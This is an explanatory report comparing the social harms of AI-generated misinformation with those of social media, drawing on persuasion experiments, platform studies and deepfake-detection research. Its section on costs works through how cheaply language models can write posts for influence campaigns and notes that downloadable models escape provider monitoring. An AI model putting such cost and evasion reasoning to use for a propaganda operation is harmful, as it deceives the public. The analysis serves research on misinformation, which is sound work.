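# Could AI-generated misinformation disrupt societies more than social media has? The evidence on persuasion and synthetic content

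## What is the worry, and how would it work?

AI-generated misinformation is false or misleading content that people produce with generative AI, computer systems that create new text, images, audio and video on request. Worry about it grew quickly after 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and made such a system available to anyone with a browser. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, cite a survey of eight countries in which 84 per cent of people worried about AI-made fake content, and another in which 86 per cent of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. Simon and Altay think the fear goes well beyond the evidence. Social media is the obvious comparison because critics had already accused it of swinging elections and setting groups against each other.

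*Misinformation* here means false or misleading content, whether or not the person spreading it knows it is false. *Disinformation* is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) uses a broad definition of misinformation that includes inaccurate and misleading material, while the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, count only outright falsehoods. The definition affects how much misinformation a study counts. For example, a website that reports only real crimes by immigrants spreads misinformation under the broad definition but not under the narrow one.

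*Synthetic content* is text, images, audio or video made wholly or partly by generative AI. A *deepfake* is a synthetic image, recording or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. A *language model* is an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to write and converse. ChatGPT and its rivals run on language models.

These categories overlap less than one might expect. New Lines Magazine's *Slopaganda Comes of Age* describes AI-made videos about the Iran war that drew millions of views, including one showing a panicky Lego Donald Trump. Viewers can tell that a Lego figure isn't real footage, so any effect the video has on them doesn't depend on their mistaking it for a recording. A language model can also change someone's mind using only true statements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large review of the evidence on AI risks, separates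 manipulation from honest, rational persuasion but acknowledges that researchers disagree about where the line is. Experiments on persuasion therefore measure more than the ability to misinform.

In this report, *social disruption* means five kinds of harm: changed votes, violence or panic, financial loss, hostility between groups, and the loss of shared trust in which people no longer agree on which sources and records to believe. Sexual deepfakes also do grave harm, but they raise a different question from what happens when people believe something false, because they hurt their victims even when every viewer knows the image is fake.

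### From a fake to a disruption

For a piece of misinformation to disrupt a society, five things usually have to happen:

1. Someone makes the content.
2. People see it.
3. They believe it, or at least move some way towards it.
4. They act on it, for instance by voting differently or joining a mob.
5. Their actions add up to something that the wider society feels.

Suppose a million people hear a fake recording of a bank's chief executive saying that withdrawals will stop on Friday. If 10 per cent of them believe it and 5 per cent of the believers go to take out their money, 5,000 people turn up at the branches. Whether this causes a bank run depends on how many customers the bank has and how other people react to the queues. These figures are invented, but the same calculation applies to other fakes: the number of people who act is the number reached, multiplied by the share who believe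 and the share of believers who act. A hundred recordings therefore do no more damage than one if the same million people hear them and no more of them believe.

Each question below addresses one part of this chain. Research on the price and realism of synthetic content helps show how easily people can make it, and audience data and counts of what circulates help show how many people see it. Opinion experiments test whether it changes what people believe, and studies of petitions, donations and voting test whether it changes what they do. The record of elections, riots and markets shows whether those actions have ever combined to disrupt a society.

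Trust can also break down without anyone believing a fake. A person who has merely heard that convincing fakes exist may dismiss a true recording. Some propagandists want this loss of trust. Georgetown University researcher Josh Goldstein points out in the McCourt School's *Full-Spectrum Propaganda, Explained* that state campaigns sometimes aim to make people disengage from a topic altogether, and that exposing a campaign can itself lower trust.

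### Why AI might do more than social media did

Nieman Lab quotes Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, as saying that social media had already made it free to send a message to a billion people, which left production as the only cost. Ahmed says AI makes production free too, and calls the combination the "thermonuclear age of disinformation". On this view, AI supplies content for social media to distribute rather than replacing social media.

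The argument that AI will supply more posts is fairly weak on its own, since there were already plenty. The stronger argument rests on two further abilities, one of which is conversation. A leaflet or a post gives every reader the same words and cannot answer an objection, whereas a chatbot can reply to the specific doubt a person has just typed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, in which talking with a language model changed opinions more than reading a 200-word persuasive message from the same model.

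The other ability is faking a crowd. People judge a position partly by how many others seem to hold it, and Renée DiResta, a Georgetown researcher who studies online manipulation, says in the McCourt School interview that fake likes and shares create a false impression of support. Propagandists did this long before generative AI, but their accounts often misused slang or copied text from elsewhere. Language models write the way a given community does and can hold a conversation. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Political Disinformation and AI* on Schneier on Security, imagines an AI-run account that mostly behaves normally, posting about its made-up daily life and joining interest groups. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that groups of such accounts could coordinate to fake a consensus, though they say the harms depend on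 how platforms and governments respond.

### Why it might not

Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics* found opinion on AI misinformation divided into two camps ahead of the 2024 elections. The sceptical camp expected that even if AI led to more misinformation, the extra misinformation would have little effect.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) give the fullest statement of this position in *Misinformation reloaded?*. They argue that false content was never scarce, since it is cheap to make and rarely sits behind a paywall, and that most of it goes unnoticed. The average internet user consumes very little of it, while a small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people with low trust in institutions, consumes most of it. More supply would spread further only if these users wanted false stories that they could not already find, and there is no sign that they do. A false claim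 also has no effect until somebody sees it, and AI does not increase the limited attention people have.

Simon and colleagues make a similar argument about quality. Photoshop has let people fake photographs for decades, and most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets, so they would never see the improved fakes. AI can also help journalists. Because there is far more reliable content than misleading content, Simon and colleagues calculate that the appeal of misinformation would have to rise 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance toward misinformation. Kapoor and Narayanan agree in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They write that generative AI "merely gives bad actors a cost reduction, not new capabilities", and argue that distribution was always the hard part.

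Persuasion is also difficult for well-funded campaigns. Simon and Altay note that spending in the 2024 US election cycle passed $15 billion, yet good studies keep finding that political advertising has small effects. Voters already have party loyalties and group identities, and a new message shifts their views only slightly.

So both sides accept that production has become very cheap, but they disagree about whether it is still as hard to get people to see and believe misinformation. The sceptics' argument from supply and demand is convincing for fake posts and images, which have to compete with everything else in a feed, but less convincing for conversation. In 2023 Simon and colleagues mentioned only in a footnote the idea that chatbots could befriend people at scale and then feed them misinformation, calling it "entirely speculative at the moment". AI companion apps have since attracted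 tens of millions of users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Their popularity removes one reason for leaving the scenario out, though it does not show that the scenario is happening, since a person who confides in a chatbot is not necessarily talking to a propagandist.

Demand for misinformation may also be less fixed than the sceptics' argument requires. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) observes that people rarely want to be misinformed. They want material that is cheap and useful, or that entertains their friends and raises their standing. A propagandist can tailor content to those wants more freely than a reporter can, because a propagandist need not stick to the facts. Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the sceptics' evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media.

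### How to read a persuasion effect

Much of the evidence on belief comes from randomised experiments. For example, researchers might recruit 2,000 people and toss a coin for each. Those who get heads chat with a language model that argues for building more nuclear power stations, while those who get tails have no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rates their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100. If the first group averages 59 and the second 50, the persuasion effect is 9 percentage points. Because people were assigned at random, the two groups should be similar in age, politics and temperament, so the conversation is the best explanation for the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues measured effects this way and found an average of 9.4 points across the conditions they tested.

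A 9-point effect is an average shift, not the share of people who changed sides. Everyone may have moved by 9 points, or a tenth of the group by 90. Percentage points translate directly into a share of people only when the outcome is a yes or no, such as whether someone signed a petition. Relative figures can also make a small difference sound large. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation with one model, GPT-4o, was 41 per cent more persuasive than the *static message*, a fixed text that people read, but the difference was 2.94 points.

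Chance can also produce a gap between groups, and it tends to produce larger gaps in small experiments. Suppose individual ratings in the nuclear example have a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 30 points. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 9-point gap runs from about 6 to 12. With 50 people in each group, it runs from about −3 to 21, so the same gap would be compatible with no effect.

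The choice of comparison matters just as much. In the immigration half of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), some participants watched an unrelated video, some watched a video of a human advocate arguing for immigration, and some discussed it with a chatbot. Comparing the chatbot with the unrelated video shows whether AI persuades, while comparing it with the advocate comes closer to showing whether AI adds anything to what campaigns can already do. The second comparison was uneven, though, because the advocate's video lasted 30 to 60 seconds and the chat could run for more than eight minutes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists an experiment in which AI-written propaganda moved opinion by 21.2 points, compared with 23 points for real covert propaganda written by humans.

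Often there is no experiment, and researchers can only compare people who happened to see something with people who did not. Advertising research shows that such comparisons can be badly wrong. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, set aside the control groups from 663 randomised advertising experiments on Facebook and tried to recover the results by comparing users who had seen each ad with users who had not. They could adjust for more than 5,000 characteristics of each user. The experiments had shown median increases of 29 per cent in outcomes such as page views, 18 per cent in outcomes such as adding an item to a shopping cart, and 5 per cent in purchases. The better of their two statistical methods gave 83, 58 and 24 per cent. Facebook picks the audience for an ad partly by predicting who will respond, and many of those people would have bought the product anyway.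 Analysts cannot just discount such estimates by a standard amount, because the error can go in either direction. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) describes an earlier exercise with 15 Facebook experiments in which the direction was unpredictable.

Misinformation raises the same difficulty. People who distrust institutions are more likely to seek out false stories, so a survey can find that readers of false stories trust the government less without showing whether the distrust or the reading came first.

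Experiments avoid that problem, but only by guaranteeing exposure. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants and required at least two turns of conversation; the average was seven. The researchers say it is unclear whether people would keep up such demanding political discussions outside a survey. If a 9-point effect held in ordinary life and 2 per cent of a country's adults had the conversation, the national average would move by 0.18 points. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about what that percentage would be. The calculation can also underestimate the effect, because people who change their minds go on to talk to others, and an experiment that pairs one person with one chatbot does not measure what a fake crowd might do.

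## How much disruption has social media caused?

Researchers can study social media in ways they cannot yet study AI-generated misinformation, because billions of people have used the platforms for years. Researchers can pay some users to stop, change what others see, or compare towns that adopted a platform early with towns that adopted it late. Experiments on individuals mostly find small effects on political attitudes, while some comparisons between places link social media to street protests and attacks on minorities.

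### Paying people to leave

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Afterwards, those users knew less about the news, and their policy views were 0.10 standard deviations less divided along party lines. Any change in *affective polarisation*, dislike of the other party and its supporters, was too small to distinguish from chance.

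Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, ran a much larger version with Meta, which owns both platforms. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and offered a randomly chosen 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the vote. The rest got $25 to stay off it for one week. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block any result.

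Leaving Facebook had little effect on most outcomes. It lowered affective polarisation by 0.031 standard deviations, which the researchers did not count as significant after correcting for the number of outcomes they tested. Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so the estimate, if right, equals about a year and a half of that growth. The data rule out an effect larger than 0.04 standard deviations on whether people thought the election legitimate, and one larger than about 1.6 percentage points on turnout. People who left Facebook participated less in politics, but mainly because they posted less about it and signed fewer online petitions.

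Leaving Facebook appeared to have only a slight effect on belief in misinformation. People who left were better at telling true stories from false ones by 0.042 standard deviations, though this result was also not statistically significant after the correction. College graduates outscored other people on the same test by 0.57 standard deviations. Those who left were less likely to believe three false claims, including that fraudsters had cast millions of ballots. But they were worse at recognising recent news events, by 0.098 standard deviations, so users had apparently been learning about the news from Facebook as well as being misled by it.

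Leaving Facebook seemed to reduce support for Donald Trump by the equivalent of 1.16 percentage points of the two-party vote within the sample. The result fell just short of the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance, so it may be noise. If it held up, it would matter a great deal, because a one-point shift is larger than the margin in several states that have decided recent presidential elections, so small effects on individuals could still change who wins.

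The experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina had the opposite result. In *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021) had people leave Facebook for the week around the July 2019 commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide, when talk of the war intensifies. They expected the break to soften attitudes towards other ethnic groups, but the people who left regarded those groups less favourably, by 0.24 standard deviations. The whole effect came from people in ethnically uniform towns. Those who left spent more time with friends and family, who in such towns mostly belong to the same ethnic group, so Facebook may have been the more ethnically mixed environment.

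That explanation was proposed after the results were known. Only 353 people completed the study, and more dropped out of the group that had to leave Facebook. *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023) repeated the design in Cyprus and found no overall effect, although part of the sample showed the same difference between people in uniform and mixed surroundings. Arceneaux and colleagues (*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, 2024) paid people in France to leave Facebook during the 2022 presidential election, and found that those who left were neither more nor less polarised than those who stayed. Facebook's effect on a person's attitudes seems to depend a good deal on what replaces it.

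### Changing the feed

A *feed* is the stream of posts a user scrolls through. On most platforms, an algorithm chooses and orders these posts, largely to hold the user's attention. Critics have long suspected that this ordering divides people. Meta and its academic partners tested this during the 2020 US election campaign by altering the feeds of consenting users.

Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the "echo chamber"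 idea directly in a study of 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, they cut the share of the treated group's feed that came from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups from about 54 per cent to 36 per cent. The treated users saw less uncivil language and less content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation, but none of eight attitude measures changed, including belief in false claims. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, reducing reshared posts did not change attitudes either.

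Many people found these results more reassuring about social media than the evidence justifies. Politics made up only about 7 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw, so even a drastic change to the feed altered relatively little political content. Nyhan and colleagues could also rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Affective polarisation has historically grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year, so the experiment could have missed an effect equal to more than five years' growth.

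A more basic problem is that all of these experiments took away something people had already used for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both turning the algorithm off and turning it on. In the summer of 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers could assign 4,965 American users to one or the other for about seven weeks without the company's help. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the assignment either left their feed unchanged or switched the algorithm on.

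Switching the algorithm on moved people to the right on current issues. They became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Across all questions on policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had already been using it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to whom people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and 58 per cent fewer by news organisations. Some people who were new to it began following conservative activists, whose posts they would keep seeing in a chronological feed.

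If that is right, the 2020 experiments on Facebook's ordering could have shown no effect even though the algorithm had mattered earlier. The explanation is uncertain because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey did not capture, and the comparison for switching the algorithm on includes only about 1,200 of them. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off changed affective polarisation or party loyalty.

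Changing a social media feed seems to shift affective polarisation only if it changes the right posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which a browser extension reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. A language model flagged political posts that showed at least four of eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence. These posts made up about a tenth of the average feed. Participants who had almost all of them pushed far down their feeds for a week rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, while others who were shown extra ones for a week rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each shift with about three years of the national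 trend. Both confidence intervals nearly include zero, and it is not known whether the change lasted beyond the survey on the following day. Most participants did not notice that the extension had affected their feed, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

### Comparing towns and cities

Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied attacks on refugees in Germany after the large arrivals of 2015. They tracked how often posts about refugees appeared on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany, a far-right party, and estimated how heavily each municipality used social media. When these posts became more frequent, attacks rose more in municipalities with heavy social media use than in otherwise similar ones.

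That pattern alone would prove little, since heavy-use towns might have more people who were already hostile and who reacted to the same events on television. But Müller and Schwarz found that the link between posts and attacks largely disappeared during Facebook and internet outages. The residents and their opinions had not changed from one week to the next, so the result is hard to explain without social media. The study suggests that Facebook helped spread a national surge of anger to the people who acted on it, not that it created the hostility.

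VK, Russia's dominant social network, spread first among students at St Petersburg State University, where its founder, Pavel Durov, had studied. Students who overlapped with Durov joined early and brought in friends from home, which gave their home cities an accidental head start that had little to do with politics. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) compared cities by how many students they had sent to the university in Durov's years, while accounting for how many they had sent a few years earlier or later. They estimate that a 10 per cent increase in VK's penetration raised the probability of a protest during the 2011 wave by 4.6 per cent and the number of protesters by 19 per cent.

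VK seems to have done this by making it easier for people who were already unhappy to find each other and agree on a time and place to protest. It did not do so by turning people against the government, since support for the government was, if anything, higher where VK was more widespread. The protesters objected to fraud in a parliamentary election, and many readers will see the protests as democracy at work rather than as harm.

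Social media also makes it easier for people with worse aims to coordinate. *Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019) used the same head start and found that higher VK penetration led to more ethnic hate crime, but only in cities where nationalist sentiment was already strong. The effect was larger for crimes with several perpetrators, as one would expect if the network helped them to organise. A survey experiment also suggested that VK had made young and less educated people more xenophobic, so persuasion probably played a part.

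Myanmar is the most cited example of social media causing mass violence, but the statistical evidence is weaker than the accusation suggests. *When Facebook Is the Internet* uses uneven mobile phone coverage as a stand-in for access to Facebook. Places with access did not generally see more or worse ethnic conflict, despite evidence of a hate campaign on the platform. The exception was the region of the Rohingya crisis, where there are signs that conflict was slightly more likely. Phone coverage is a crude measure of what people saw, and it can't capture the effect of propaganda on soldiers or officials stationed elsewhere. *Social Media Alone Isn’t Making Us More Intolerant* (Samet, Arriola and Matanock, 2025) also draws on Myanmar to argue against blaming the platforms alone.

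### Why the two kinds of study can disagree

Studies of towns can detect effects that surveys of ordinary users miss, partly because social media may change the behavior of only a tiny minority. If it made one extra person in every 100,000 willing to attack a refugee hostel, a country of 80 million would have 800 more people willing to do so. An experiment with 20,000 participants would probably include none of them, and its measure of average hostility would not noticeably change. Studies of towns count the attacks themselves, so they can detect a change in so few people.

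Experiments in which individuals deactivate their accounts can also miss social media's effects on group coordination. A person who deactivates an account can still hear about a rally from friends who kept theirs. The rally takes place either way, so the experiment finds no effect on it. If everyone in the city lost access at once, the rally might not happen. Economists call such society-wide consequences "general equilibrium" effects, and Allcott and colleagues say their design cannot capture them.

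The control group causes a similar problem with attitudes. In a hypothetical case, Facebook has made politicians and television harsher, which has raised everyone's hostility by 5 points on some scale, whether or not they use Facebook. Using it adds 1 more point. People who quit for the experiment lose only that 1 point, because they still live in the same country and watch the same television. The researchers would correctly report an effect of 1, although Facebook's total effect on its users is 6. Nobody knows the real ratio, and the effect shared by users and non-users could even be negative if journalists and fact-checkers responded to the platforms by doing better work.

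Five weeks off a platform is also too short to undo friendships, habits and followed accounts built up over ten years, and people who leave one platform often go to another. In the 2020 experiment, people who left Facebook spent extra time on other social media and news apps, equal to about a quarter of the usual time on Facebook's app. For people who left Instagram, the extra time was over half of the usual time on Instagram's app.

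The larger effects are not necessarily the true ones. The studies of places depend on an accident being unrelated to everything else that drives violence or protest, and that is harder for a reader to check than random assignment. They cover particular countries in unusual periods, and because they compare one town with another, they too miss whatever social media did to the whole country at once. The two kinds of study mostly answer different questions, and both answers can be right, because a platform can leave the average user's opinions nearly unchanged while helping a few people do something widely noticed.

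### How much of it was misinformation?

The results so far depend very little on anyone believing something false. Hostile posts can be sincere opinion, and a message that gives the time and place of a march is usually accurate. Estimating how much of the disruption is due to misinformation requires knowing who saw it and how it affected them.

Most Twitter users saw little misinformation during the 2016 American presidential election. *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) matched Twitter accounts to American voter records and found that 1 per cent of users accounted for 80 per cent of exposures to fake news sources. Russia's covert campaign in the same election had a similarly narrow audience. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) combined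 survey answers from about 1,500 American users with the posts that could have reached them from Russian accounts, and found that 1 per cent of the users received 70 per cent of the exposures. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump, saw the most. Ordinary news outlets and American politicians reached users far more often than the Russian accounts did.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to these accounts and changes in people's attitudes, polarisation or voting. Their study was not a randomised experiment and covered only Twitter, so it can't rule out an effect on Facebook or an indirect effect through news coverage of the campaign. Still, posts that went mainly to committed supporters seem unlikely to have moved many votes. Open political advertising also had little effect. According to a Cato Institute brief on a study of political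 advertising on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, an extra $1,000 of spending gained at most 8.7 votes from people who would otherwise have stayed at home.

A falsehood with a narrow audience can still do harm if it reaches the wrong people. A rumour can also matter in one place for a few days, as during the 2024 riots in Britain, without noticeably changing national averages. But a narrow audience limits how far false stories can shift a whole population, and Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) worked out that limit for one important case in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*.

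In experiments with 18,725 people in total, the researchers measured how much reading a headline changed people's intention to get vaccinated against Covid-19. They used those results, along with crowdsourced ratings and machine learning, to predict the effect of each of 13,206 vaccine-related links that circulated on Facebook in early 2021. Then they multiplied each link's predicted effect by the number of times people had seen it, and added up the products.

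Each view of a story that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered intention to get vaccinated by roughly 1.5 percentage points, but American users saw these stories only 8.7 million times. Spread over 233 million users, that is about 0.04 views each. Multiplying by 1.5 gives a loss of around 0.06 points per user, close to the 0.05 that Allen and colleagues report. Unflagged links that still encouraged doubt about vaccines did less damage per view but reached far more people. They lowered intention by an estimated 2.28 points per user, 46 times as much. The best-known example is a Chicago Tribune story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination. Nearly 55 million people saw it, over six times the views of all the flagged stories together. Nothing in it was false, but someone who read only the headline could easily conclude that the vaccine had killed the doctor.

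The totals are rough estimates, despite their decimal places. The experiments measured people's intentions immediately after reading, and adding up the views assumes that the effects neither fade nor overlap. People who sought out flagged stories may also have already made up their minds, in which case those stories had even less effect than estimated. Still, only a very large error could reverse a ratio of 46 to 1.

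The ratio also depends on moderation. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook during the U.S. 2020 Election* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) found that the reach of misinformation fell dramatically when Facebook moderated most aggressively. Flagged stories got few views partly because Facebook was limiting their spread, so the ratio would be different on a platform that stopped doing so.

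### A defensible baseline

The experiments suggest that several weeks of ordinary social media use raises hostility between groups by a few hundredths of a standard deviation, and that concentrated exposure to hostile posts raises it by about two degrees on a 100-degree scale. The best estimate is that access to Facebook shifts votes by about one percentage point, with a real chance that the true effect is zero. Social media did its clearest damage by adding to attacks on minorities in Germany and Russia, where hostility was already strong. Leaving Facebook changed neither people's confidence in the election nor their trust in other news sources. None of these studies measured financial loss. The estimates also leave out any effect social media had on everyone at once, so they are better read as a minimum than as the whole effect.

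Outright falsehoods seem to account for only a small share of the disruption from social media, mostly among people already inclined to believe them. If misinformation also includes true stories that mislead, its share could be large, at least for vaccines, where researchers have estimated it. Much of the rest comes from hostile opinion, algorithms that favour activists over newsrooms, and the ease of organising a crowd. Some of the harm isn't political. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) found that deactivating Facebook before the 2020 election improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, about twice the estimated change in affective polarisation.

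A technology that only produced more fabricated stories would therefore be adding to what was probably one of the smaller sources of harm.

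## How cheap and how convincing is synthetic content?

Governments were buying propaganda cheaply long before language models could write it. Much of it comes from *influence operations*, which are organised and usually covert efforts to sway public opinion, often through fake accounts or outlets. Reporters investigating Russian operations found people paid a few dollars an hour to write posts. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) used those reports to estimate how much money a language model would save.

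### The price of a post

The Russian workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour. A post therefore cost between 6 cents and $1.91, and Musser's average is 44 cents.

Musser then supposes that the workers stop writing and review a model's drafts instead, posting the good ones and throwing away the rest. Four quantities decide the cost:

- *h*, the price of a human-written post
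- *a*, how many times faster a worker can review a draft than write a post
- *c*, the fee for generating one draft
- *p*, the share of drafts that are good enough to use

Each draft costs *h* ÷ *a* to review and *c* to generate, and the operation has to pay for 1 ÷ *p* drafts to get one it can use. So:

cost of a usable post = (*h* ÷ *a* + *c*) ÷ *p*

A human-written post costs 44 cents. If a worker reviews drafts five times as fast as they write, each review costs 8.8 cents. In 2023, OpenAI charged about a quarter of a cent for a GPT-4 draft, so generating and reviewing one cost about 9 cents. If three in four drafts are usable, each usable post costs about 12 cents. Musser didn't know how much faster reviewing is than writing, and so tried values from 2 to 10 times. On average, using a model saves money once about a quarter of its drafts are usable, and a very reliable model cuts the cost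 of writing by up to 70 per cent.

AI companies charge by the *token*, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. Musser allows 40 tokens for a short post. GPT-4 cost $60 per million tokens of output. By 26 November 2026, one of the smaller models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, cost $0.18 for the same amount, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026). The table applies both prices to a campaign of 100,000 posts, keeping the other figures from the example.

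| Who writes the posts | Workers' pay | Model fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $44,000 | none | $44,000 |
| GPT-4 at 2023 prices, with people reviewing | $11,733 | $320 | $12,053 |
| DeepSeek at November 2026 prices, with people reviewing | $11,733 | $1 | $11,734 |
| DeepSeek at November 2026 prices, with nobody reviewing | none | $0.72 | $0.72 |

The price of machine text fell more than 300-fold, but the campaign with human review became less than 3 per cent cheaper, because reviewers' pay was already nearly all of its cost. An operation saves that pay only if it trusts the model enough to stop checking its drafts. In 2023 Musser thought most campaigns would keep their reviewers, except those that only wanted to distract people and didn't care about the quality of each post. Models have become much more reliable since then. An operation that checked one draft in twenty would spend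 about $440 on review.

These fees cover only the finished text, as Musser's do. Instructions and hidden reasoning cost extra, but 1,000 more output tokens per post would add only $18 to the unreviewed campaign. At the prices Yotta Labs (2026) gives, the finished text would cost $2 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna ($0.50 per million output tokens) and $200 with the far more capable GPT-6 Astra ($50 per million).

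These savings are small for a government. Musser estimates that a campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million by using a model that produces usable drafts three-quarters of the time. Two groups of accounts, one linked to Serbia and the other to Saudi Arabia, each appear to have posted about 17 million tweets before December 2021, mostly without the help of modern language models, so the cost of writing was not much of an obstacle. The savings matter more to a lone activist or a small firm that has $500 and could not have raised $44,000. Governments may gain more from quality than from savings, since a model can word every post differently and avoid the copied text that helps investigators spot fake accounts.

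Companies that sell access to a model can watch for propaganda and close the customer's account, but they can't see what people ask of a model running on their own computers. Musser found that monitoring hurts a propagandist only if there is no good alternative. In a campaign of 10 million posts, strong monitoring could cost the operation as much as $3.5 million by forcing it back to human writers. If a freely downloadable model is 90 per cent as good, the cost falls below $250,000 because the propagandist can switch to it. Such models are now easy to find. Franzen (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* that DeepSeek lets anyone download that model and use it commercially.

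### Pictures, voices and video

Images, recordings and video used to take more skill to make than text, so AI could lower their prices more. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 costs $30 per million output tokens, or about 12 cents for a 4,000-token picture. When the company opened its Sora 2 video model to developers in October 2025, it charged 10 cents a second, or $6 for a minute of footage. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that used a cloned Joe Biden voice to discourage them from voting in the primary. The Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024) cites reports that the audio cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make.

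The same fakes would not have cost much more to make before generative AI. In their essay on 78 election deepfakes for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that hiring a photo editor, video editor or voice actor to make the deceptive ones would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars each. AI has therefore made convincing fakes available to people with no budget or contacts, but campaigns with money could always get them.

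### What remains expensive

Musser's model covers only the cost of writing posts, and Musser warns that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more. A campaign that spreads 100,000 posts over 50 days, at 20 posts per account per day, needs 100 accounts. Each account needs a believable history and some followers, and if the platform removes it, the campaign loses those followers and has to build them up again with a new account.

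AI can keep up an account's small talk, but it can't make real people follow the account. However much a campaign spends per voter persuaded, most of the money probably goes on reaching people rather than on writing the messages.

An Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 reached readers through existing news outlets instead of building its own audience. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the operators used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The stories cost almost nothing to write. But because the operators used ChatGPT, OpenAI was able to find the operation and shut it down.

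### Can people tell?

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. On average, people correctly judged whether something was real or synthetic 55.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48.9 to 62.1 per cent, so people may have done no better than guessing. Accuracy was 52 per cent for text, 53 per cent for images, 57 per cent for video and 62 per cent for voices, but the confidence intervals are too wide for the order to mean much. Training, or help from a detection program, raised average accuracy to about 65 per cent.

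Those papers tested generators from 2024 and earlier, and newer tests give no sign that people are getting better at detecting synthetic content. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time. When listeners heard a clone and a recording of the person it copied, they judged the two to be the same speaker about 80 per cent of the time.

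KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes an experiment on political video that researchers at Utah Valley University released in June 2026. The researchers asked 632 Americans how they would vote on a made-up ballot initiative, showed each of them one video for or against it, and asked again. Some of the videos showed a real speaker and others a deepfake. Almost 60 per cent of the people who saw a deepfake said it was real, compared with half of those who saw a real video. Those who were most confident were three times as likely to be wrong.

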